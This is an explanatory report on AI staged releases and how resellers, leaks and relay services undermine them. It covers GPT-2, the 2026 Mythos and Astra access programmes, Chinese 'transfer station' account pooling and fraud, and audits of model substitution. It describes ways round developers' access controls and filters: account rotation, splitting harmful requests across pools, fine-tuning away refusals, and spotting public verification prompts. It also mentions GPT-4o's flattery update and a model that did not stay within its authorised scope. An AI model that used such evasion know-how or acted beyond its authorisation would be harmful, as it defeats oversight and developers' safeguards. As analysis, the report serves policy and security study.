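# Resale and Redistribution of AI Models and Their Effect on Staged Release

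## What does a staged release control, and what do resellers sell?

In a staged release, a developer opens an artificial intelligence (AI) model to users in steps, deciding before each step whether to proceed. The first users are usually researchers or a few approved organisations. Paying customers or the general public follow, sometimes with some of the model's abilities blocked. Developers use the time between steps to watch for misuse and test safeguards, and some hope that outsiders will use it to prepare for what the model can do. This approach depends on the developer controlling who can use the model at each stage. Resellers, leaks and altered copies weaken that control because they can give people access ahead of schedule or let them keep it after the developer has withdrawn the model.

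### Weights, checkpoints and access

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and change it. Developers save the weights many times during training, and each saved version is a checkpoint, which may be unfinished, current or old. With a closed model, only the developer and its hosting partners hold the weights, and everyone else can only send requests to the model. Software sends these requests through an API (application programming interface), which also returns the model's answers. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, usually under a licence.

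*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) uses two OpenAI models to show the practical difference between closed and open-weight release. When an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a closed model, turned out to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. If the same fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

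Safeguards follow the same pattern. The developer of a closed model can add filters, separate programs that check requests and answers and block some of them, but people who run a downloaded model can leave the filters off. They can also fine-tune the model, or train it further, until it stops refusing harmful requests. Casper and colleagues write that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a developer can at best hope to make this laborious.

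### GPT-2 and its replication

Staged release, as AI developers now understand it, goes back to GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs by predicting one word after another. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would withhold the trained model for fear of malicious uses and release a much smaller one as an experiment. In May, the company replaced this refusal with what it called a staged release, as MIT Technology Review reported later that year.

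*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the schedule for releasing GPT-2. The model came in four sizes, measured in parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. OpenAI released the version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August. The largest, with 1.5 billion, followed on 5 November, as Synced reported in *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). OpenAI worried about fake news, impersonation in email and automated abuse on social media. Larger models wrote more reliably, so it wanted to learn from each size before releasing the next.

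Four research institutions studied the larger versions of GPT-2 early. Some received the model itself under a non-commercial agreement, and others used a secure interface that returned samples of its text. Their results informed OpenAI's final release decision. Readers surveyed by Cornell University gave the 355-million version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91, and OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the largest. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI also watched public forums and found people talking about misuse, but no sign that they were writing the code for it.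 Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this is weak reassurance about states or organised criminals, who do not plan in public forums.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University did publish theirs, described in *OpenGPT-2*. They put the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy online while OpenAI's public version stopped at 774 million. Two master's students with no earlier experience of language modelling had done the work. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model, and rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. They estimated that training cost about $50,000 in rented computing. By their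 own measurements, the copy performed much like the original on most test sets.

The Brown group argued that OpenAI's delay could work only if GPT-2 was hard to copy, and that they had just shown it was not. OpenAI largely agreed. It wrote in November that motivated actors could replicate language models without any release, and that it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case. The staged release controlled OpenAI's copy of the weights for nine months, but others could gain the model's abilities sooner without stealing or reselling anything.

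A second early staged release went wrong sooner. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022 and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Critics also worried about who gets early access, because auditors who depend on a developer for it may hesitate to publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early users instead. In the two most prominent staged releases of 2026, the developers still chose them.

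### Current practice: Mythos and Astra

GPT-2's staged release ended with its weights public. The developers of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra kept the weights private throughout, and at each step they gave more customers access or relaxed the safeguards for some of them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) called this strategy selective access and described both companies as converging on it for the models with the strongest hacking abilities.

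Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. The company said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Anthropic's plan to give access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. They would use the model to repair their own systems before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic would not release it more widely until it had better safeguards, which it planned to test first on a less dangerous model.

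On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. By then the initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also argued for haste because the company expected many rivals to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic added that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for general access.

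One week later, Anthropic announced Fable 5 for general use. Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Anthropic rerouted Fable users' questions about certain dangerous subjects to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which it said happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It lifted the safeguards in some areas for a small group of defenders using Mythos 5. The two announcements seem inconsistent unless this rerouting was the safeguard that Anthropic had lacked a week earlier.

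The pairing was still in place in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes that month's versions of Fable and Mythos as one model, with the Mythos version open only to vetted organisations and customers' data kept for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. The arrangement has had problems. A small group of outsiders got into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, and a US export order in June interrupted access for approved customers.

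OpenAI staged GPT-6 Astra by ability as well as by customer. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI classed the model as its first to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already delayed parts of the development and release to strengthen protections. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company had also begun encrypting checkpoints, which makes sense because an unreleased checkpoint may already have the abilities the developer is holding back.

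The rollout began two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak cybersecurity programme got access first, with ordinary subscribers and API developers to follow "in the coming days". Only a small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions. OpenAI planned to offer them next through Daybreak Blue, the lower of two approval tiers it had introduced in August. In late November, however, OpenAI's Daybreak help page still listed Astra with standard safeguards for organisations that had only Blue approval. It listed reduced refusals only for organisations approved for the higher tier, Daybreak Red, where they stay off until an administrator enables them and the user's request calls for them.

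A developer can also decide not to proceed to the next stage. OpenAI held back its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September because the model did not stay within its authorised scope as well as the company wanted. It released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported.

### Four goods that change hands

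People who obtain a model outside the developer's release schedule may have the weights themselves or only a working login to someone else's server. The table lists four goods and how much control the developer has over each.

| What changes hands | Who can revoke it | Do the developer's filters still apply? | Is the trade authorised? | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nobody, once copies exist | No, the holder can leave them off | Yes for open-weight models within their licence; no for leaked or stolen weights | Good for open downloads and for some leaks; no public evidence of an open market in stolen frontier weights |
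| Access to a closed model | The developer or its hosting partner, by closing the account | Yes, at the level set for the account that sends the request | Yes through cloud platforms and disclosed routing services; no through resellers without permission | Good |
| Modified versions | Nobody, for downloaded copies; the developer, if the model stays on its servers | Not on downloaded copies | Depends on the licence and on the modification | Good for free sharing, weaker for paid trade |
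| Recorded outputs | Nobody, once someone has saved them | Only at the moment when the model writes them | Depends on the developer's terms | Developers report attempts to collect outputs; evidence of sales is thinner |

The developer keeps more control over access than over the other goods that resellers sell, because every request still runs on a machine operated by the developer or its partner. But the filters are set for each account, so if an organisation with Daybreak Red approval passed on its access, the buyer would get the reduced refusals that OpenAI had granted to the seller. The approval may be the scarce part of such a deal. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Mythos 5.2 costs the same per request as the public Fable 5.2, so price alone does not determine which customers use which model.

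Weights are the most serious loss for a developer. The Stable Diffusion leak shows that they can get out during a staged release. There is no good public evidence of an open market in stolen weights of the most advanced closed models, though a private sale might leave no public trace.

Most modified versions descend from open-weight models, and it is easy to observe people sharing them. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and report that altered image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. These findings show that modified models are widely distributed, but provide little evidence of how many people pay for them. Some developers also allow fine-tuning of closed models through an API, but the altered model stays on the developer's servers and the developer can shut it down.

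Recorded outputs are a model's saved answers. They are useful to a competitor mainly for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers so that it gains some of the same abilities. To help people build detectors, OpenAI published text in May 2019 from all four sizes of GPT-2, including the two whose weights it was still withholding. Today developers try to prevent large-scale collection of outputs. Fable 5 sends questions about distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly*. OpenAI has reported more attempts by outside groups to distil its models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*. Both are evidence that people want the outputs, but neither shows that the outputs are traded.

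### Authorised and unauthorised distribution

A company can legitimately sell access to another company's model. Participants in Project Glasswing could reach Mythos Preview through Anthropic's API or through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry, cloud platforms that host models from several companies. Anthropic decided who could take part. OpenAI similarly offers some Daybreak models on Bedrock. On a smaller scale, a disclosed routing service forwards a customer's request to one of many models and tells the customer which model and which host produced the answer. In these arrangements, the developer has agreed to the sale and can require the intermediary to pass its rules on to the final user.

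A reseller is any party that sells access to another company's model, with or without permission. When a reseller lacks permission, the developer's checks cover only the reseller's account, and the developer may not know who is sending the requests. OpenAI's Daybreak rules forbid resale, proxying (relaying requests on behalf of others) and any use by outside customers. A security firm that lends its Daybreak login to a client therefore breaks the rules, even if it charges nothing and the client's purpose is defensive. OpenAI refers companies that want to serve outside customers to a separate partner programme.

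Access to ordinary closed models often depends on the user's country. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each banned users in China or restricted their access, according to *Apple AI tools come to China after two-year delay*, an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News. Some of the people shut out buy access from unauthorised resellers, which relay requests through their own pools of accounts. Chinese developers call these resellers transfer stations (中转站). Unauthorised resale of access has the fullest public record of the four trades in the table, partly because resellers have to advertise to find customers.

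## How do resellers sell access to closed models?

An unauthorised reseller needs accounts that the developer will accept, a server in a country the developer serves, and customers who cannot buy directly or do not want to pay full price. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, written in May 2026 by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, is the fullest public description of the trade. It focuses on Anthropic's Claude models because Chinese programmers like them and Anthropic does more than its competitors to keep Chinese users out. Qian relied on desk research and informal conversations, so her account is more reliable on how the trade works than on its size.

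### One request, there and back

Suppose a programmer in Shanghai wants Claude to help her write code. Anthropic does not sell to users in China, so she signs up with a transfer station and pays in yuan through WeChat Pay or Alipay. The station gives her an API key, a long password that identifies her to its server. She replaces Anthropic's web address with the station's in her coding tool's settings. After that, the tool works much as it would for a customer in a supported country.

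Her request goes first to the station's server, which is outside China. Software there picks an account from a pool and sends the request to Anthropic as if the account holder had written it. Some stations instead send requests through a cloud platform that hosts Claude. The station then passes the model's answer back to Shanghai. The Korean columnist 안광섭 (Ahn Kwang-seop, 2026) explains in *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* that Anthropic sees the account and the foreign server's internet address, but not the programmer. The station sees her questions, her code and every answer, and can keep copies.

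Most stations run one-api or its successor, new-api, according to *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Both programs are free and have honest uses, such as spreading a company's own requests among its several API accounts.

A request that really reaches Claude through a transfer station still passes through Anthropic's filters, so Qian goes too far when she writes that American developers do not control inference (the running of the model) for the station's customers. But Anthropic cannot easily tell whether two requests came from the same person, and if it closes an account over one customer's misuse, the station can move that customer to another account. Qian also points out that someone could divide a harmful project into innocent-looking requests and spread them across the station's pool of accounts. She gives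 no example of anyone doing this, but the pool would make it easier.

### Suppliers, operators and sub-resellers

The station buys most of what it needs from other businesses. Account merchants register accounts in bulk or buy them from their owners. Other suppliers provide phone numbers, payment cards and ways past identity checks. According to Qian, some of them recruit people in poorer countries to complete the checks in person. She compares this with the black market in iris scans for Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that identifies people by their irises. In that market, merchants collected scans in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for under $30. People recruited to complete identity checks may later find their faces linked to fraudulent bank accounts.

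Resellers also seek corporate accounts. According to the Indian newspaper DT Next, which was relaying Korean coverage of an American report, some create shell companies outside China, for example in the United States or Southeast Asia, and sign them up as business customers of Anthropic or Amazon Web Services (AWS). Anthropic's contract would then be with a company in a permitted country, though the eventual users could still be in China.

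The station's operator takes payments, distributes requests and replaces accounts as Anthropic closes them. Operators compete openly. Public directories rank stations by price and reliability, and Matt Lenhard, in a July 2026 study of these services, also found price-comparison sites and affiliate programmes. One directory runs a daily lottery for API keys, according to extracts from the study that skybrian collected in *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*.

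Most operators seem to be small businesses, but at least one may belong to an AI developer. According to Ahn, Anthropic alleged in September 2026 that the Chinese company MiniMax ran a relay through a separate firm that hid the connection, and that the relay sold only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Ahn discloses that he helps MiniMax enter the Korean market.

Transfer stations sell directly to individual programmers, companies that route their internal work through them, and app makers who build Claude into their own products. The users of those apps may not know that a transfer station is involved. Sub-resellers buy access wholesale and sell it in small packages on the shopping site Taobao.

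The chain is hard to break because almost nobody owns all of it. If Anthropic closes an account, the operator takes another from the pool. Separate businesses guarantee to replace closed accounts within 24 hours, according to Ahn. If a station shuts down, its suppliers can sell to a competitor and its customers can find another station in a directory. Customers lose any money they prepaid, but they need only a new address and key to switch.

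Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes networks of fraudulent accounts spread across Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms, with no single point of failure. One network ran more than 20,000 of these accounts at once. It mixed AI companies' distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to detect.

Chinese law puts some limit on how large a transfer station can grow. Operators must register AI services and pass a security assessment, and transfer stations generally do neither. Qian reports that small stations usually escape punishment but that the risk rises with size. This probably helps keep the market fragmented, which makes Anthropic's task harder.

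An attempt to stop Poison Claude, a service that sells cheap access to Claude for cryptocurrency, only partly succeeded. The identity-security company Okta investigated the service and reported it to Anthropic and to Cloudflare, which carried its web traffic. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the main website. But as of 16 July 2026, it had declined to act against a second domain that handled customers' requests, according to Okta's *Free tokens for sale*. New customers would have seen the warning, while existing customers' software could have kept using the second domain.

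### How can the price be so low?

Developers charge API customers by the token, a short piece of text. Transfer stations usually charge 1 yuan for tokens that cost $1 at the developer's list price. At about 7 yuan to the dollar, the customer pays about 14 cents for them. This pricing convention goes back to the months after ChatGPT's launch, when resellers sold access to stolen or bulk-bought OpenAI accounts, according to gogoduck912, a personal blog about the market.

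Resellers can make money at this price by sharing a subscription among customers. Anthropic's largest Claude Max plan costs $200 a month and lets a subscriber use far more than $200 worth of tokens. At 7 yuan to the dollar, a reseller pays 1,400 yuan for the plan and, charging 1 yuan per dollar of usage, breaks even after selling usage with a list price of $1,400. If 30 customers share the plan, each has to use about $47 worth and pay 47 yuan for the reseller to break even. Further sales are profit until the group reaches the plan's limits. A rate of 6.5 yuan to the dollar would lower the break-even point only to $1,300.

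This calculation leaves out the cost of servers, staff and replacement accounts, and it assumes the account stays open. If Anthropic closes the account after ten days, the reseller has only those ten days to sell the $1,400 of usage. Quicker bans therefore make subscription sharing less profitable, even when a new account is easy to get.

Some sellers charge even less. Poison Claude's operators say they charge 5% to 15% of list price, depending on the model. Lenhard found a package offering the equivalent of $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. In the extracts, he converts this to 13 cents per dollar of credit, but 425 yuan divided by 3,333 is 0.13 yuan, or less than 2 US cents. The table shows how much usage a reseller would have to sell at each price to recover the cost of a $200 subscription.

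| Offer | Customer pays per $1 of usage at list price | Usage needed to recover $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transfer-station rate, 1 yuan per dollar | About 14 cents | $1,400 |
| Poison Claude, highest rate | 15 cents | About $1,330 |
| Poison Claude, lowest rate | 5 cents | $4,000 |
| Package in Lenhard's study | About 1.8 cents | About $11,000 |

A reseller would struggle to get $11,000 of usage out of one subscription. The seller of that package was probably getting accounts for almost nothing, or giving customers less than they paid for.

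#### Free credits and discounts

Accounts that come with free credit cost the reseller very little. Qian describes merchants who register Anthropic accounts in bulk to collect the $5 credit for new users. At the usual rate, each credit sells for 5 yuan, or about 70 cents, so the merchants profit only if registering an account costs less than that.

Poison Claude's operators say on their website that they pool accounts with bonus credits, such as the $100 AWS offers to new customers, and route each request to one of those accounts. At their stated prices, they sell $100 of credit for $5 to $15. Okta thinks they probably obtained the accounts through fraudulent registration, though it did not observe them doing so.

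Credits for startups are worth much more. Anthropic offers young companies between $25,000 and $100,000, and Google up to $350,000. At Poison Claude's prices, $100,000 of credit would sell for $5,000 to $15,000. A second service, Ecomagent, told customers that its discounts came from startup credits. A sample answer in its documentation carried a label typical of Google's cloud platform, but the answers Okta got when it tested the service did not, so Okta could not confirm where Ecomagent got its access.

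Other resellers buy unused allowances from account holders, or resell access that they bought at educational or corporate rates. This part of Qian's description has some independent support. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had tightened its checks on educational accounts, security-research programmes and startups because people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited these routes most often.

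#### Stolen cards and other people's chatbots

Some accounts run on stolen or fraudulent payment cards. Others belong to customers who use the service and then ask their bank to reverse the payment. The reseller gets access almost free, and the cardholder, the bank or the developer bears the loss. Qian could not establish what share of the supply comes from stolen cards. IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* found accusations in a forum discussion but no evidence of how common the practice is.

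Resellers can also send requests through a company's customer-support chatbot if the company has not restricted what people can ask. The company then pays for the answers. Willison wrote that the risk of such bills had already made him cautious about putting his own AI applications online, and that Lenhard's findings made him more cautious.

#### Cheaper models and inflated bills

A station can also save money by sending the customer's request to a cheaper model and labelling the answer as Claude Opus. Researchers in Germany documented such substitution in an audit of 17 services.

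Customers may also pay for more tokens than they need. Developers charge less for text that the model has recently processed under the same account. This discount matters in programming because coding tools send much of the same code with every request, and the customer loses it when the station switches accounts. Some operators may do this deliberately, but Qian writes that an outsider can hardly tell padding from a side effect of rotating accounts. A customer who pays 90% below list price per token can therefore save much less than 90% on a finished piece of work.

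#### Customers' records

The last possible source of income is the customers' conversations. Records of programmers working with Claude are useful for training other models because they contain real problems and code that a person has checked. Several Chinese developers said that cheap access only brings in customers and that the real profit comes from the records. In *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, users of one forum describe free relays that exist mainly to collect training data.

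Qian writes that nobody has verified whether operators systematically collect and sell the logs, but later in the same article she says that users' data "demonstrably" enters other markets. Her most concrete evidence is datasets of Claude's reasoning on Hugging Face with no clear source. Anyone with a Claude account could have produced these, so they do not show that a transfer station sold anything.

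Better evidence came in September, when, according to Ahn, Anthropic reported that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought relay-service users' conversations with Claude from a data vendor. Anthropic is both the accuser and the injured party. If it is right, at least one such sale took place, but that does not show that most operators sell records.

A low price is weak evidence that a particular reseller also sells its customers' records. Ahn argues that prices at 10% of the official rate are too low to explain without the sale of data, because somebody has to pay Anthropic for the tokens. But a reseller that uses free credits or stolen cards doesn't pay for the tokens itself, and Poison Claude's operators attribute prices of 5% to 15% to bonus credits alone.

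### How large is the trade?

The best-known figure comes from one office building in Beijing's Haidian district, an area full of universities and technology companies. An occupant told The Information that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other American models (*How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, October 2026). *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence*, an article by Ibrahim Dagher, Kevin Xiao and Tal Feldman (2026) for the legal-affairs site Lawfare, opens with the same building and links to The Information's report. Both articles therefore give the same person's count, and one building in Haidian is weak evidence about the rest of China.

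According to Ahn, The Information also reported an estimate of several thousand to tens of thousands of resellers across the country. DT Next, which got the story by way of Korea, gave only the "tens of thousands." The estimate may include very different businesses, from people who sell small packages on Taobao to operators with their own servers. For comparison, gogoduck912 estimates that there were more than 1,000 relay sites by the end of 2023.

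Lenhard measured traffic to the relays he tracks, and the ten busiest receive a combined 3.6 million visits a month. This shows a substantial market, but one person may visit several times a month to compare prices or check a balance, and visits do not measure how many tokens people bought.

Customer counts are available for only two resellers, Poison Claude and Ecomagent. Poison Claude's operators accidentally left a status page open, which showed 881 users, 872 of them active. Since almost every user is counted as active, the word may mean only that the operators have not closed the account. The Hacker News reported that Ecomagent made the same mistake and had nearly 970 users. Okta found more than half a dozen such services through underground forums and messaging apps, and believes the Chinese-language market is much larger.

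The number of visits to the largest relays alone shows that the trade is well established. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of its revenue or its share of Claude's use. Qian notes that Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026, and implies that relayed Chinese requests explain it. They may account for part of it, but Singapore also has a large technology industry.

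### Who buys, and why?

Most buyers whom researchers and journalists describe want to do ordinary work. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that academics and engineers in China said they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code and were keen to try each new version. Qian's list of buyers also includes students, hobbyists and independent developers.

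A transfer station saves programmers in China trouble as well as money. To use Claude directly, they need a virtual private network (VPN) to hide their location and a foreign payment card, and they may lose their account if Anthropic asks for identification. The station accepts Chinese payment apps, and its suppliers handle the other obstacles. Some stations also offer companies tools that remove personal information from requests. The discount matters more as programmers move from chatbots to coding agents, which use many more tokens.

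Lower prices also attract buyers who could go to the developer directly. Okta also lists privacy as a motive, because many sellers take cryptocurrency and ask for no personal information. This suits people with something to hide, but they have to trust the seller with everything they ask the model. Buyers also may not get a working account. One seller asked $40 for a trial account with an AI video service and falsely promised that it would become a paid membership. A criminal forum had already banned him for cheating customers.

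A smaller group buys access to collect answers for distillation. These buyers may send far more requests than other customers, so their share of customers is a poor measure of their share of traffic.

In the documented cases, resellers mostly offer models that people in supported countries can already buy. When Okta examined Poison Claude in the summer of 2026, the newest model it sold was Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had announced the more capable Fable 5 for general use in June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers abuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes only one case that used a model of the Fable or Mythos class, and that case involved distillation. Anthropic can report only what it caught, and resellers with access to a restricted model would have good reason not to advertise it. On this evidence, though, transfer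 stations mainly undermine the limits on who may use a model after its general release, and have done much less to give people access before then.

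## Do customers of resellers get the model they pay for?

A customer who orders GPT-5 from a reseller sees a model name, a price and the answers, but cannot see which model produced them. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) use the term "model substitution" for cases where a provider secretly answers with a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. They acknowledge that the provider may mean no harm, but the customer still cannot rely on the results.

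Substitution affects how much access resellers provide to restricted models. If they mostly sell other models under those names, fewer people get past a developer's staged-release restrictions than the resellers' advertisements suggest.

### The CISPA audit

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, March 2026, later revised) is the first systematic audit of such services. Most of the researchers work at CISPA, a German research centre for information security. They audited what they call shadow APIs, which sell indirect access to named models in places the developer does not serve, use the seller's own accounts and do not disclose where the answers come from. The definition excludes cloud platforms such as Microsoft's Azure and routing services that name their sources.

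The researchers found the services by reading other scientists' code. They began with 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 AI conferences. Of these, 92 used a language model through an API, and 21 of the 92 used a shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for the shadow APIs' server addresses, added any new services they found, and repeated the search until they found no more. They ended with 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of them from peer-reviewed conferences or journals. This method favours services popular with academics, so it may miss transfer stations that mainly serve programmers.

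Individuals who did not properly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services. A laboratory at a well-known Chinese university ran another popular service, whose catalogue listed the source of some models as "unknown". Four of the 17 had shut down by the time of the revision.

Zhang and colleagues tested only three of the services, which they labelled A, E and H. All three were popular and open to the public, and they offered models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Service E drew on more than 54 suppliers and openly described some offers in its catalogue as distilled or degraded. The researchers bought only offers that E labelled official, so their results for E probably reflect its better products.

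The audit covered eight models from each of three services between September and December 2025, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as sold by one service). Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed identification because their answers most resembled those of another model. Three more (12.5%) resembled the advertised model but deviated strongly from the official version. The remaining ten matched. The audit did not include Claude, the model that Chinese programmers seem to want most.

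The researchers also compared the quality of the answers. Through Google's own API, the company's Gemini 2.5 Flash model correctly answered 83.82% of the questions in MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from American medical licensing exams. It scored about 37% through each of the three resellers. Other models' scores barely changed; GPT-5-mini, for example, scored 78.9% through OpenAI and between 77.7% and 79.9% through the resellers.

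To test safety, Zhang and colleagues sent prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards and scored how harmful the answers were. Some resold endpoints had harmfulness scores about 0.23 points lower than the official model's, and others had scores nearly twice as high. A researcher who used a reseller could therefore have found the model safer or more dangerous than it was.

### How LLMmap identifies a model

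Asking a model its name is an unreliable test because many models get it wrong. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, found that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini gave its name as GPT-4 and that one of Google's Gemma models gave its name as GPT-3. Developers often train a model on text that other models generated, and it learns the false name from that text. A reseller can also add a hidden instruction for the model to give a particular name.

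LLMmap, the tool that Pasquini and colleagues built, relies on a model's habits instead:

1. The tester sends eight fixed questions. Pasquini and colleagues chose them from about 50 candidates because different models answer them differently, while any one model answers them in much the same way whatever instructions it has received. Useful questions include "Who created you?", requests that a model should refuse, and sentences that mix several languages.
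2. A program converts each question and its answer into a list of numbers that represents their meaning and style.
3. A small neural network combines the eight lists into one signature.
4. The tool compares this signature with stored signatures of known models and reports the closest.

Pasquini and colleagues trained the network on simulated applications with many different hidden instructions and settings, to teach it to ignore those differences. The network identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues added 18 more, including GPT-5 and the Gemini models. They counted an endpoint as failed if the closest signature belonged to another model. They recorded a strong deviation if the right model was closest but the distance was more than 1.25 times the official version's.

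LLMmap's main weakness for this purpose is that the closest stored signature may belong to the wrong model. If a reseller uses a model missing from the collection, the tool can match it to an unrelated one. Modified models are also hard to identify. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to trace 22 altered models to their parent models. LLMmap ranked the right parent first in only 5 cases and among the first three in 11. This task is harder than recognising an unmodified model, but a reseller could well be running a modified one.

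### How Model Equality Testing works

Zhang and colleagues checked their results with a second method, which doesn't require a collection of signatures. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two sets of answers to test whether they could have come from the same source. Each set needs many answers because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two answers from the same model can differ.

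The tester sends the same prompts to the official API and to the reseller, several times each. The next step is to measure how similar the answers are. Gao and colleagues got the best results with a simple measure, the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. They average this similarity within each set and between the two sets, and combine the averages into a distance:

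distance = similarity within the official set + similarity within the reseller's set − 2 × similarity between the sets

Suppose each answer is 50 tokens long. Two official answers agree at 20 positions on average, and so do two of the reseller's answers, but an official answer and a reseller's answer agree at only 12. The distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 12) = 16. If the reseller were using the official model, an official answer and a reseller's answer would also agree at about 20 positions, and the distance would be close to zero.

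Chance alone can produce a small distance. To allow for this, the tester pools all the answers, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and calculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give a distance as large as the original one, the tester concludes that the two sets come from different distributions.

In Gao and colleagues' simulations, a test using about ten answers per prompt detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. The test caught every swap between unrelated models, but only about 75% of swaps between some members of Meta's Llama family.

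A failed test shows that something differs, but not what. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from companies that openly and legally sold access to Llama models, using the same test that Zhang and colleagues used on shadow APIs. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published, some by more than a completely different model would have. A company may have compressed the model to save money, added a hidden marker to its text or made a mistake in the settings.

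### How often are the tests wrong?

Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on endpoints where they knew which model was running. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the endpoints running the advertised model and missed 5% of the substitutes. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 4.67%, about what its 5% threshold should produce, and missed 18.67% of the substitutes.

What a result means for a customer also depends on how common substitution is. Suppose that resellers substitute the model at 40% of endpoints. This rate is an assumption, chosen to be near the share that failed in the audit. Of 1,000 endpoints, 400 would then be substituted and 600 honest, and the tests would sort them as follows:

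| Test | Substituted, flagged | Honest, flagged | Substituted, passed | Honest, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 380 | 18 | 20 | 582 |
| Model Equality Testing | 325 | 28 | 75 | 572 |

LLMmap flags 398 endpoints, 380 of them (95%) correctly. Model Equality Testing passes 647 endpoints, 75 of which serve a substituted model. A customer whose endpoint passes that test would still have about a 12% chance of getting the wrong model.

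If only 5% of endpoints served a substitute model, LLMmap would correctly flag about 48 of every 1,000 endpoints and wrongly flag about 29, so a flag would be right only 62% of the time. A flag is much weaker evidence against a seller when substitution is rare than when it is common.

These calculations also assume that the error rates hold outside the laboratory. They may be higher if a reseller uses a model that closely resembles the original or tries to fool the test. Cai and colleagues describe providers that substitute the model for only some requests, or that recognise test questions and send them to the real model. LLMmap's standard questions are public, so a reseller could watch for them. Several services now display badges to indicate that their models have passed verification. Such a badge gives little assurance without regular retesting, because the operator can change the model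 at any time.

### How much of this is fraud?

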